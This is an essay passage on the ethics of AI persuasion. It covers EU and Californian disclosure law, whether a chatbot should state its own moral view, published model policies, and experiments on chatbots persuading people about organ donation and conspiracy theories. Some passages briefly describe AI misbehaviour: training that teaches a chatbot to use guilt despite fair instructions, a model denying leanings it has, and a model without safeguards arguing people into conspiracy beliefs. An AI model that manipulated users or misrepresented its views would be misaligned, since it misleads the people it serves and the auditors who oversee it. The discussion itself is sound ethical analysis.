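Laws on disclosure mostly concern the speaker's identity. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The article makes exceptions for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, and for some systems used in law enforcement (*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, ai-act-law.eu).

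The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the article. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but should influence how national authorities enforce the article. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the guidelines extend the duty to AI agents that may deal with people while doing other work, such as booking appointments or negotiating. A company that ran secret debating accounts for European readers today would therefore have to reveal that the accounts were run by machines.

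The duty to inform people about the AI doesn't require anyone to reveal the AI's purpose. The European Commission lists further duties for deployers, such as telling people about deepfakes and emotion recognition. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. If a fundraising chatbot inferred from a visitor's words that she felt guilty, and used this to persuade her, that rule would not require the deployer to tell her.

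Regulation 2024/900, which covers political advertising in the EU, comes much closer to intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that it requires political adverts to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and logic of the targeting. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think its approach would suit chatbots better than an "AI" label. Even a version for chatbots would probably not cover the donor register, unless the campaign tried to influence a vote or a law.

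In 2018, California passed a bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law does not cover the donor chatbot, because registration is neither a purchase nor a vote, and it probably would not have covered the Zurich accounts either. A commercial bot that discloses it is a bot could still hide its sponsor and its aim without breaking this law.

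| Law | Identity | Intent | Sponsor | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| Regulation 2024/900 | No | Yes, for political adverts | Yes, for political adverts | Only for targeting with personal data |
| California's Senate Bill 1001 | In deceptive sales and election messages | No | No | No |

The AI Act therefore guarantees people in Europe the one disclosure that made no measurable difference to persuasion in the UK experiment. That result doesn't justify repealing the requirement, because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine, even if knowing doesn't change how persuaded they are. But the disclosure offers little protection from a chatbot that everyone already recognises as a machine.

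### When the cause is good

Disclosing the intent to persuade seems to have a downside if the persuader is right. Suppose the donor chatbot would win 1,000 registrations a year if it disclosed its intent and 2,000 if it didn't. In Britain, only about one death in a hundred happens in circumstances that allow donation, so each year's 1,000 missing registrations might eventually mean up to ten fewer donors, each of whom could have saved several lives. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this trade-off for governments and other institutions that want to build support for good causes.

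How much the lost registrations matter depends on how listeners respond to the disclosure. If they examine the arguments more carefully and reject the weak ones, most of those registrations are ones the health service should not have had. If they distrust everything the chatbot tells them, some will reject accurate information that would have helped them decide. The experiments can't distinguish these responses, because none compared accurate and inaccurate persuaders with and without disclosure. Some extra caution is reasonable, given how often persuasive chatbots get facts wrong.

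If the aim is hidden, people may also find out. In the book experiment, participants learned which books were sponsored and could exchange their choice for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in every group with a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels, so disclosing early didn't prevent disappointment later. Donors who felt tricked could leave the register and encourage others to leave too.

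Recruiting donors isn't an emergency, so the health service would do better to use a chatbot that says it is one, accept that it will persuade a smaller share of people, and show it to more of them, for example when they renew a driving licence. People who are asked to join the register are deciding about their own bodies, which is a strong reason not to rely on a mistaken belief about who is advising them.

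### Disclosures that fade or mislead

People may stop noticing a disclosure once they have seen it many times, as most of us have with cookie notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mention this possibility but have no evidence on it, since each participant saw only one disclosure before one conversation. Repeated exposure could also help. Salvi and colleagues expect that people may become better at detecting persuasion as they get used to AI in shops.

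A disclosure that has a smaller effect on opinions hasn't necessarily failed. Some visitors may ignore the notice and learn nothing from it, but others may already know that the donor chatbot is an advocate. Asking visitors afterwards what the chatbot was for would distinguish the two groups.

A disclosure can also give people false confidence. If honest persuaders carry labels, listeners may assume that an unlabelled chatbot is neutral. A deployer could also describe the chatbot's aim as "helping you make an informed choice" when its instructions mention only registrations. Even a true disclosure can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't correct for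 it enough.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. Publishing the chatbot's instructions would help, but a model doesn't always follow them. In five of their 1,500 conversations, the chatbot declined to persuade and offered a neutral comparison. Three of those five participants had just read that it would try to change their opinion.

Publishing the instructions also doesn't reveal how the model was trained. They might require it to be fair even though training that rewarded registrations had taught it to use guilt. An auditor would need to know what the training rewarded and read a sample of real conversations. If the chatbot was making visitors feel guilty, the health service would have to retrain it, because a notice about its good intentions would be false.

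## Stating a moral view or staying neutral

A visitor who knows that the donor chatbot is meant to argue for registration may still ask, "But what do you think?" The notice about the health service's aim doesn't answer her question, because she is asking for the chatbot's own judgement. The chatbot could reply in four ways.

| Option | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Claim neutrality | "I have no view on whether people ought to register." |
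| Decline to say | "I'd rather not give a view of my own, but I can go through the arguments." |
| State a view and argue for it | "Yes, I think you should, and here's why." |
| State a view and give the other side a full hearing | "I lean towards yes. Here's the best case against it, which may convince you more than it does me." |

A claim of neutrality is false if the model has a stable leaning. Declining to state a view, which this field calls *reticence*, does not mislead anyone about whether a view exists. If the model has no settled view, saying so is more informative to the visitor than refusing to answer.

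### Four roles for a teacher

Teachers have argued about the same choice for decades. Thomas Kelly's *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986) describes four roles they can take. Under *exclusive neutrality*, teachers keep controversial questions out of the classroom. Under *exclusive partiality*, they steer pupils towards one answer and leave out or play down the others. Under *neutral impartiality*, they lead a fair discussion and keep their own views to themselves. Under *committed impartiality*, which Kelly defends, they also lead a fair discussion but share their own views.

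The chatbot's fourth reply is committed impartiality. Its third becomes exclusive partiality if it leaves out the other side. Its first two are compatible with neutral impartiality but don't guarantee it. An article from the EdCan Network, a Canadian education organisation, uses Kelly's work to explain why. It describes neutrality as a personal stance and impartiality as a discipline in how one teaches. Teachers who never reveal their opinions can still steer a class through framing, emphasis and their choice of material. Likewise, a chatbot could say "I'm neutral" and then list nine arguments for registering and one against.

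Kelly's advice hasn't persuaded every teacher. *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, a 2006 study, reports interviews about it with twelve secondary teachers in a rural American county. They generally preferred to act as impartial facilitators and not disclose their positions, partly because nobody could guarantee a tolerant classroom. The sample is too small and local to show what the profession thinks, but the worry is sensible, since a pupil who disagrees with the teacher may have to do so in front of thirty others.

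That worry mostly disappears in a private chat, because the donor chatbot doesn't mark the visitor's essays and she can close the window. But when a teacher states a view in a classroom, some pupil will often object, and the rest hear the objection. The visitor hears only the chatbot, so she depends entirely on it to present the other side fully. Teachers can also show pupils what it looks like to hold a view and later change it, while a chatbot that forgets every conversation can show only what it looks like to hold one.

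### Why trial lawyers may not say what they think

American trial lawyers can't choose among these roles. Rule 3.4(e) of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, set out in *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel* (2022), forbids them, in a trial, to "state a personal opinion as to the justness of a cause" or to give an opinion on whether a witness is credible or the accused is guilty. States make the model rules binding by adopting them, and the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes this one in the same words.

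The U.S. Supreme Court explained the reasons for the ban in *United States v. Young* (1985). Billy Young's company had sold fuel oil to a refinery and certified it as crude. His lawyer told the jury that nobody in the courtroom, including the prosecutors, believed Young had meant to defraud anyone. The prosecutor replied that he did believe Young had meant to. The court found that both lawyers had behaved improperly, but it let the conviction stand. It saw two dangers in a prosecutor giving his opinion: jurors may think he knows of evidence they haven't seen, and they may trust the government's judgement instead of their own.

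Both dangers apply to the donor chatbot. A visitor may assume that a machine trained on a large share of everything ever written has weighed evidence she will never see. And if the chatbot is on the health service's website, its opinion appears under the health service's name.

The comparison with a courtroom is limited because the website has no opposing lawyer. A reticent advocate leaves the visitor with one side of the argument, so the health service would have to provide the other side another way, for example by offering the balanced version of the chatbot one click away.

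Mahoney's *Lawyers' Statements of Personal Opinion to the Court* criticizes New Zealand's 2008 version of this rule, which forbids lawyers even to appear to convey a personal opinion on the merits. He points out that a lawyer who believes her own argument conveys her opinion whenever she makes it. Replacing "I think" with "I submit" doesn't change this, and good advocates also show conviction through their voice and manner. A chatbot's confident prose can also convey conviction. If a health service only deleted "I believe" from its chatbot's vocabulary, it would comply with the letter of a rule like 3.4(e) but achieve almost nothing.

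Mahoney would keep a strict rule for prosecutors, who must act fairly and impartially, allowing them to state only the opinions that a fair presentation of the case requires. He would discipline other lawyers only when they argue their own case instead of the client's. Under this division, a campaign group's chatbot, which people expect to be partisan, resembles a defence lawyer. A health service is closer to the prosecutor because it has public authority and obligations to the people it is trying to persuade.

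One advantage of a blanket ban over a looser rule is that jurors have no reason to take a lawyer's silence as a sign of doubt, as they soon would if lawyers could vouch for the clients they believed in. The health service faces a similar problem, because it would be tempted to test the model first and let the chatbot state its view only if that view favoured registration and so helped the campaign. To avoid this, the health service should decide whether its chatbot will state a view before it finds out what the view is.

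### The case for stating a view

The argument for stance disclosure runs as follows:

1. A persuader's moral leaning affects which considerations it selects and stresses, even if it never mentions the leaning.
2. Listeners can allow for a leaning only if they know about it.
3. Offering people moral reasons respects them as reasoners.
4. So a persuader with a moral leaning should state it and give its reasons.

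The first premise is familiar from teaching. *Shifting out of Neutral* (2001), an article about new teachers, calls it a mistake to think that a teacher can be a neutral supplier of facts or a referee standing above the dispute. Like teachers, language models have to choose what to mention first and what to call things. But the premise matters less for the declared version of the donor chatbot. That chatbot picks its arguments to favour registration because the health service told it to, and the visitor knows this, so the model's own leaning may add little. The premise matters more for the balanced version, where nobody has chosen a side, any slant comes from the developer's training, and the visitor isn't watching for it.

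The second premise is true, but knowing about a leaning is not enough to correct for it. In the coin-jar experiment, people who learned of their advisers' financial interest still discounted the advice too little. Something similar seems to happen with moral advice. Krügel, Ostermeier and Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice on trolley problems swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most of them thought they would have given the same answer without the advice, which makes its influence hard for them to discount.

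When a chatbot says "I lean towards registering", the visitor learns which way its choice of what to mention may be slanted, which should make her more careful. She also learns that a system she may consider clever favours registering, which could make her less careful. Learning that an adviser earns commission, by contrast, gives her only a reason for caution.

### Persuasion as respect

The third premise comes from Daniel Galley's *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), a philosophy dissertation about persuasion between people. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, chatting with Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has his arguments ready but keeps quiet because he decides she is too irrational to follow them. Galley thinks this is paternalistic because David avoids persuading her out of distrust in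 her capacity to engage with his reasons, and assumes he is the better judge of what she can handle, on a moral question that is hers to decide.

Galley argues that silence can be paternalistic, using an example from Seana Shiffrin in which one person refuses to help another with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies on others too much. If she just refuses, she puts her judgement in place of his, whereas explaining her reason and persuading him to do the work himself would respect his judgement. Galley's obligation is only prima facie, so other considerations can outweigh it, and it applies only when distrust is the motive. David may keep quiet because Rebecca has six tables to serve, because he lacks the evidence, or because their worldviews are too far apart for argument to help.

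George Tsai argues that giving reasons can itself be paternalistic. In his example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and a philosophy doctorate, and her father Peter wants her to choose law. On the evening he hears of her offers, he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, and won't hear her side. Galley replies that the problem is how Peter gives his reasons, since he offers too many at once, presents them too forcefully and won't listen. A persuasive chatbot can easily repeat all of these mistakes. The one in the contest with elite debaters, for example, normally wrote nearly 300 words at a time.

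Galley calls the fault in such cases an "authoritative air". In his example, Agnes wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan and to understand why, but thinks hearing Olivia's objections would be a waste of time. Olivia can still reason freely, so Agnes hasn't taken away her autonomy. But Agnes treats her only as someone who receives reasons. Galley draws on Colin Marshall's idea of "rationality respect", which requires people to offer each other reasons and to be open to learning from each other. A donor chatbot that can never concede that a visitor has good reason to decline would have the same fault, even if it were polite.

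Galley defends offering reasons in order to change someone's mind, which a speaker can do without giving their own verdict, as barristers do. His argument therefore supports the declared chatbot about as well as the stance-stating one. It is also unclear whether a machine can respect anybody, so the argument applies most safely to the people in charge. If managers at the health service removed the moral arguments from the chatbot because they thought the public couldn't cope with them, they would be treating visitors as David treated Rebecca.

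### The case for reticence

One reason for a persuader to keep its view to itself is to avoid encouraging moral deference. If a friend tells you that the main road is two miles north, you can reasonably believe her without knowing how she knows. But many philosophers see a problem with believing an act is wrong just because somebody says so. Galley explains the difference with Sarah McGrath's distinction between *opaque* evidence, which suggests that a claim is true without showing why, and *transparent* evidence, which also shows why. "I think you should register as an organ donor" is opaque, while "One donor can save several lives, and you give up nothing while you're alive" is at least partly transparent, because the other person can see how it bears on the conclusion and can dispute it.

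Galley thinks deference matters most with beliefs that help make us who we are. He imagines Jillian, who believes she should go to medical school only because her father believes it. She may be right, but the decision isn't really hers. Choosing what happens to one's body after death seems to be a decision of this kind, at least for people who care about it.

Giving reasons along with the view helps to prevent deference, but a listener can still accept the verdict and ignore the reasons. People who ask chatbots for moral verdicts in ordinary conversations rarely dispute the answer. Galley calls it inadvertent deference when a listener accepts a verdict without thinking it through, although the persuader expected her to, and he doesn't blame the persuader. That seems right for a mother and daughter, but it is less convincing for a health service with 100,000 conversations on file, which can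 predict that a certain share of visitors will defer, though not which ones. A better reply to the worry about deference is that it isn't always bad. A woman who knows she is too angry with her brother to judge him fairly may do well to rely on somebody calmer.

A second reason for reticence is the scale of these systems. Suppose a million people ask someone whether they ought to register, and 2 per cent of them adopt whatever view they hear. If each person asks a different friend, and 55 per cent of the friends are in favour, 11,000 people move towards registering and 9,000 move away, a net change of 2,000. If they all ask the same model and it is in favour, 20,000 people move towards registering. The model is no more persuasive than a friend, but its net influence is ten times as large because its errors, if it makes any, don't cancel out.

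A defender of disclosure can answer that an unstated leaning has influence on the same scale. If the model never states its view but consistently puts the arguments for registering first, it may also move thousands of people one way, and fewer of them will notice. This is a good reply when the leaning affects how the model selects or orders the arguments. Withholding the view then hides the problem, and only changing the model's output or having people consult a variety of models would reduce it. But when the model can give a fair summary despite its leaning, stating its view adds a new influence.

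The third reason is that a machine hasn't earned moral authority. People come to trust a priest, a doctor or an aunt on moral questions after seeing how that person lives and what the advice leads to. A chatbot has no life to inspect and doesn't suffer if its advice turns out badly. One reply is that an argument needs no authority, and that the chatbot could state its view tentatively and explain what it rests on. That works for a listener who examines the argument, but it doesn't justify giving weight to the opaque part of the message, the bare fact that the machine is in favour, unless the machine's judgement deserves it.

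Shiffrin's carpentry example shows an awkward feature of all these reasons for reticence. A chatbot that withholds its opinion because users would rely on it too much is refusing to help them for their own good. As in the example, the remedy is to give the reason: "I'd rather not say, because people tend to adopt my answer, and this decision is yours." A developer can also be reticent because it distrusts its model rather than its users. Galley's account gives no grounds for condemning this, since he allows people to hold back when they doubt their own grasp of a subject.

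### Whether neutrality is possible

Arguments about neutrality often go wrong because the word has several meanings. A persuader is neutral in its *aim* if nobody designed it to favour a side, in its *treatment* if it gives each side the same care, and in its *effect* if it leaves people's opinions unchanged. The balanced donor chatbot is neutral in its aim and could be fairly neutral in its treatment. But nobody can guarantee that it will be neutral in its effect, since accurate information about donation may well lead more people to register, or fewer.

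Even neutral treatment requires judgements that aren't neutral. Somebody has to decide which objections to mention, whether to write of "giving" organs or "removing" them, and whether a view held by 2 per cent of the public gets as much space as one held by 60 per cent. Fisher and colleagues argued this about politics in a 2025 paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, but they also recommended ways to approximate neutrality, such as declining some questions, presenting a range of reasonable views, being open about a system's biases, and having many systems with different leanings so that no single one dominates. These approximations can conflict. Declining to discuss abortion and setting out four positions on it are both attempts at neutrality, but only the second helps someone who is trying to make up her mind.

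Developers have also begun to measure even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and another model judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Newer models have since replaced these, and the scores may be biased because Anthropic tested its own product and used its own model as judge. The test also can't detect relevant points that both replies omit.

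OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions to look for several kinds of bias, including unequal coverage and the model expressing a political opinion as its own. A model that practised Kelly's committed impartiality would therefore lose marks on OpenAI's test however fairly it treated the other side, but it could still get full marks for even-handedness on Anthropic's. OpenAI is roughly measuring neutrality, while Anthropic is measuring something closer to impartiality.

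Neither test would reveal much about the donor chatbot, because attitudes to organ donation don't divide neatly into political left and right. The health service could write its own pairs of prompts, asking the model to help one person explain to her family why she registered and another explain why she didn't.

### What stating values does to trust

No published experiment seems to have given people the same arguments from a persuasive AI and varied only whether it stated a moral view of its own. The nearest evidence is about scientists who state their values. Elliott, McCright and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2017 about an imaginary scientist who reported on the health effects of BPA, a chemical in some plastics. In some versions, she first said what she valued. They found that stating values may lower a scientist's credibility with the public, but the effect depends on whether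 the audience shares her values, whether her conclusion goes against those values, and whether she is recommending a policy.

When Hicks and Lobato repeated the work in 2022, a scientist who said she put public health first fared better than one who put economic growth first. Which value a speaker discloses may therefore matter at least as much as whether she discloses one. If this also applies to chatbots, a chatbot might gain trust by stating a popular value and lose it by stating an unpopular one, regardless of which was more honest. A deployer that cared only about registrations would then have a reason to choose the values its chatbot claimed.

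In a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues, about 2,500 people judged information with the help of AI assistants, some of which had a political slant. People did better with the slanted assistants than with the neutral ones but trusted them less. Their judgement improved most when the assistant's slant was opposed to their own, presumably because it gave them something to argue with. These results are encouraging for a chatbot that states a view, but the study compared slanted assistants with neutral ones, so it can't show what effect disclosing a leaning has.

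In the UK experiment, a card announcing the chatbot's assigned stance halved persuasion. This doesn't establish what would happen if a chatbot volunteered its own judgement.

A health service could fill this gap fairly cheaply. It could take the declared chatbot, keep its arguments fixed, and randomly assign which of the four replies it gives to "what do you think?", provided that the model's tested leaning made the reply true. One model can't truthfully both have a view and lack one, so the researchers might need different models, or could compare only declining with stating. Besides counting registrations, they would need to ask visitors a week later why they had registered, because citing the chatbot's opinion would be a much worse answer than giving a reason to register.

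### What two developers ask of their models

A model's developer has usually decided how it answers "what do you think?" before any deployer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own with the user. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, describes the aim as helping users make their own best decisions while avoiding "steering users with an agenda", with objectivity as the default. On moral questions, the model should generally set out the relevant considerations without taking a side, though it may say plainly that something like slavery is wrong. But *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, by the trade publication Maginative, quotes the document as stating that "refusing to discuss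 a topic is itself a form of agenda", which rules out Kelly's exclusive neutrality.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also favours reticence on divisive questions. It asks Claude to offer balanced information, not volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues, and follow norms of "professional reticence" like those of people who serve the whole public. Claude may decline to give its view when asked. Anthropic gives the scale argument as a reason for caution, since Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person could. But Anthropic objects to deliberately vague answers that only avoid controversy, and says Claude should state plainly what the evidence clearly supports.

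| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own opinions | Objective by default | Reticent by default on divisive issues |
| Contested moral questions | Present the main views, usually without taking a side | Present the main views fairly |
| An agenda of the model's own | Forbidden | Claude may have values, but should be wary of promoting its views |
| Manipulation | Counts as a way of steering the user, as does hiding relevant facts | Forbidden; influence that Claude wouldn't want to disclose is a warning sign |

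The two policies would often produce similar replies, but they reflect different ideas of what a good model is. OpenAI treats a good model as one without aims of its own, and adds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is not a goal for its models to pursue autonomously. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to be discreet about them, as a judge or a civil servant is. A model trained to OpenAI's ideal could truthfully claim neutrality if the training had worked completely, but one trained to Anthropic's ideal should decline to answer rather than claim neutrality, because it may well have a view.

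OpenAI's picture, in which the model has no moral views, is simpler to explain to the public but more fragile. Models have fairly firm leanings on moral dilemmas, whatever their developers intended, and a model that is supposed to have none may deny the ones it has. Anthropic's picture avoids this mistake, but users have to accept that the system has moral views it withholds from them, and some will find that worse.

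Both documents let a deployer assign a stance. OpenAI lets developers and users override most of its guidelines within fixed limits, and its ban on agendas covers only the model's own. Anthropic lets deployers switch off balance for uses such as debate practice, and its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to arguing a side on request. Under either document, the donor chatbot could therefore argue for registration without the model having to believe what it says. That changes when the visitor asks what it really thinks, because she is asking for a sincere assertion. If the health service wants the chatbot to answer with a view and a fair account of the other side, its instructions must ask for both without specifying what the view should be.

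## What a machine may persuade people to believe or do

A persuader can argue for something it shouldn't even if it states its aim, makes only true claims and answers honestly when asked for its own view. Suppose a savings chatbot did all this while persuading a pensioner to put her money into one risky company. Her complaint would be about what the chatbot persuaded her to do, and disclosing more would not resolve it.

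### Eight principles from 1999

Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander wrote what Stock and colleagues call the classical reference on ethical persuasive design. They addressed their eight principles to the people who create persuasive technology. Three concern what the technology is for:

- The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical if it came about without the technology, or without any persuasion.
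- The creators' motives must be ones that would be acceptable in ordinary persuasion.
- The creators must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.

Another four principles concern the means of persuasion. Creators should respect users' privacy as much as their own, closely examine any technology that passes personal information to others, disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, and never misinform. The final principle is a golden rule that creators should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

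Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander distinguish a persuader's motives from his intent. In their example, three people want a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One cares about the stranger's health, one has a family farm to support, and one hopes the stranger will eat something rotten. Their intent is the same, but most people would judge them differently because of their motives. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also hold persuaders responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have predicted. If the stranger dies of a rare allergy to kumquats, the persuader is not to blame, but he would be if the allergy were common. A health service that runs a donor chatbot can predict that some families will quarrel over a relative's registration, so by this principle it should advise visitors to tell their families.

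The disclosure principle exempts cases where disclosure "would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal". This exception nearly cancels the principle. In the UK experiment on disclosure, telling people about a chatbot's aim and hidden instructions halved its effect, so anyone with a good cause could claim the exception. The ban on misinformation has no such exception. A bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder breaks the ban, despite the kind motive. The reason given is partly practical, since people who discover that one device gave them false information may stop trusting all of them.

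### The golden rule and the zealot

The golden rule forbids a common kind of hypocrisy. For example, a casino owner who would never let a machine talk him into gambling away his savings may not build one that does this to others.

A rule that asks people to put themselves in another's place does not restrain a zealot who keeps his own ideals when he imagines being that other person. A man who believes that everyone should refuse blood transfusions would consent to be persuaded of this, since he already believes it and is glad that somebody once persuaded him. He would also accept the consequences, including his own death. The philosopher R. M. Hare faced the same difficulty in the 1960s with an imaginary Nazi who sincerely wanted to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

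Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander saw part of this problem. They admit that some people would consent to being persuaded of things that many others find objectionable, and they rely on their other principles to handle such cases. The principle on outcomes would stop the zealot if we could agree that refusing transfusions is unethical, but the golden rule would then add nothing to it.

They also support the golden rule with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose rules without knowing who in society they will be. This suggests a stronger version of the golden rule, in which the zealot does not know whether he will be a zealot. He has to ask whether he would let anyone with equally strong convictions use such a machine on those who disagree. If he wouldn't want his opponents' chatbot trying to persuade his own children, he has a reason not to build his. His confidence in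 his belief no longer helps him, because he is judging a policy on persuasion rather than the belief itself.

The golden rule can also be too strict. A woman who never drinks would not consent to be persuaded that two glasses of wine a week are fine, but she could properly build a chatbot that persuades heavy drinkers to cut down to that amount. One could reply that she would consent if she were a heavy drinker, which is sensible but changes the question from what the creator would accept to what is good for the listener.

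### Five standards for the end

Writers on persuasion appeal to at least five standards when they say that a machine may argue for something.

| Standard | The persuader may argue for something if... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's own goals | she already wants it, or it serves something she wants | People can have harmful or conflicting goals |
| The listener's interests | it is good for her, whether or not she wants it | Somebody else has to judge what is good for her |
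| Reflective endorsement | she would approve of it with good information and time to think | Nobody knows beforehand what she would approve of |
| Benefit to others | it helps other people enough to justify the cost to her | It can justify asking almost anything of her |
| Well-established fact | the evidence for it is strong and experts broadly agree | It covers few moral or political conclusions |

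Persuasion can be judged by whether it serves the listener's own goals. This standard fits what Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, calls rational will views. On these views, paternalism is wrong because it replaces a person's judgement about what to pursue, or how to pursue it, with the paternalist's supposedly better one. An agent that helps someone do what she has already decided to do doesn't replace her judgement. But someone with anorexia may ask for help to eat less, and the agent should refuse.

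Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, report proposals to judge machines that influence behaviour by the Belmont Report, a 1970s American statement of research ethics. Such machines would have to leave people's free will intact and bring benefits that outweigh their risks. The two requirements are useful together because each limits the other. The Belmont Report also asks for justice in who gets the benefits and who bears the risks, which matters when a persuader asks one person to give something up for another.

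Tarsney's test for manipulation is based on reflective endorsement. A deployer can ask earlier users whether, on reflection, they endorse what they were persuaded to believe or do, but cannot know whether the current user would.

The standard of well-established fact must apply to the conclusion, not just to the statements that support it. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) illustrate why in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*. Daphne knows that a shop has unexpectedly closed for the day, but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in its window says so, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All three statements are true, but they lead Charles to believe that the shop is open, and he sets off for it.

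### Persuading people for their own good

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone sound reasons can be objectionable even when the end is good for her. He thinks it is paternalistic when the persuader distrusts her ability to find and weigh the evidence herself, the persuasion conveys this distrust, and it intrudes on her deliberation before she has had a chance to think the matter through. The father who overwhelmed his daughter with statistics about law school on the evening she received her offers met all three conditions.

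Galley replies that each condition is a matter of degree. Anyone who tries to persuade someone must think that person has missed something, so all persuasion involves a little distrust, which can't be wrong in itself. The father could have pointed out one article his daughter might not have seen, said that the choice was hers, and asked what she thought of the article. This is a good reply to anyone who takes Tsai to condemn rational persuasion in general, but it doesn't refute his point about bad cases. The reply also gives designers a practical goal, since they can easily set how many arguments a chatbot offers and when.

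Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be objectionable but disagrees about why. As Harter presents it, Tsai's view is that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life. Harter thinks it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Harter's account is easier to apply to a website. A visitor who clicks on "Give me the case for registering" wants to hear the arguments, even if the health service doubts that she would have found them herself. A visitor who has typed "please stop" doesn't want to hear another argument, however good it is.

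Mitchell and Douglas broaden the objection by listing five features that can make influence wrong: it interferes with someone's autonomy, leads her into a mistake, treats her as less than an equal, harms her, or comes from someone without the *standing* to influence her in that way. Standing depends on the relationship and on timing. A wife may press her husband to exercise more, but an acquaintance who did so would be overstepping. Persuading someone too early takes away her chance to think first. Persuading her after she has firmly decided may be even more disrespectful, because it implies that she decided wrongly. They regard all these wrongs as *pro tanto*, meaning that a strong enough reason can outweigh them.

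It is unclear whether a chatbot has the standing to interfere in a person's choices. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that friends and partners may interfere in ways that strangers may not, because they share a history, know each other well, have joint projects, and trust and depend on each other. A chatbot that a visitor has just met has none of these. But Tsai also thinks that paternalism by institutions seldom insults us the way paternalism by people we know does, partly because institutions address everyone at once. For example, a woman is less likely to be offended when an official says that Americans should save more than when a relative says that she should. A chatbot belongs to an institution, but like the relative it tells one person that she should save more, by name if she has given it, and it answers her excuses.

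A chatbot that encourages visitors to register as donors is not paternalistic in the strict sense, because paternalism aims to benefit the person being persuaded, and registration benefits someone else. Visitors can still find the chatbot disrespectful, for much the same reasons people object to paternalism, if it lectures them or keeps pressing after they refuse.

### Quitting smoking and giving up a conspiracy theory

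The easiest case is a man who wants to stop smoking and asks a chatbot to talk him out of it whenever he is tempted. His goals, his interests, his considered judgement, his family's health and the medical evidence all favour quitting. He may sometimes want a cigarette more than he wants to quit, but he set up the chatbot because he expected that. It remains to ask which means of persuasion the chatbot may use and whether he can switch it off for good. If his employer had instead installed the chatbot to cut insurance costs, quitting would be the employer's goal until he adopted it.

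Correcting a conspiracy theory is harder because few believers ask to be corrected. In the main experiments, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three exchanges, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

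Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025. Further work by Costello's group indicated that the effect came from the factual counter-evidence and largely disappeared without it. This makes the case look fairly safe. Most people want their beliefs to be true, so a persuader that gives them accurate evidence serves that goal, even if the evidence is unwelcome.

But the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In experiments that Costello and colleagues released in 2026, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without its safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. So the standard of well-established fact can be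 useful as an instruction to the model, because it hampers arguments for false conclusions more than arguments for true ones. It is not complete protection, because Daphne could have followed it exactly.

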